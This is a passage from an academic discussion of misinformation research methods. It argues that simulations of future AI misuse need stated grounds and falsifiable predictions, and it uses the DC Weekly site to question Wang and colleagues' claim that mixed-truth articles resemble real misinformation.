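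These successes do not justify every simulation. Researchers who test a future use need a reason to expect it, such as a falling cost or a new ability, and should describe it precisely enough that later cases could count against their prediction. An argument about future use also does not support claims about the present, such as Wang and colleagues' claim that mixed-truth articles are closer to real misinformation. DC Weekly only partly supports that claim, because its operators mixed truth and falsehood mostly across the site rather than within individual articles, placing a few invented stories among thousands of articles based on existing news.
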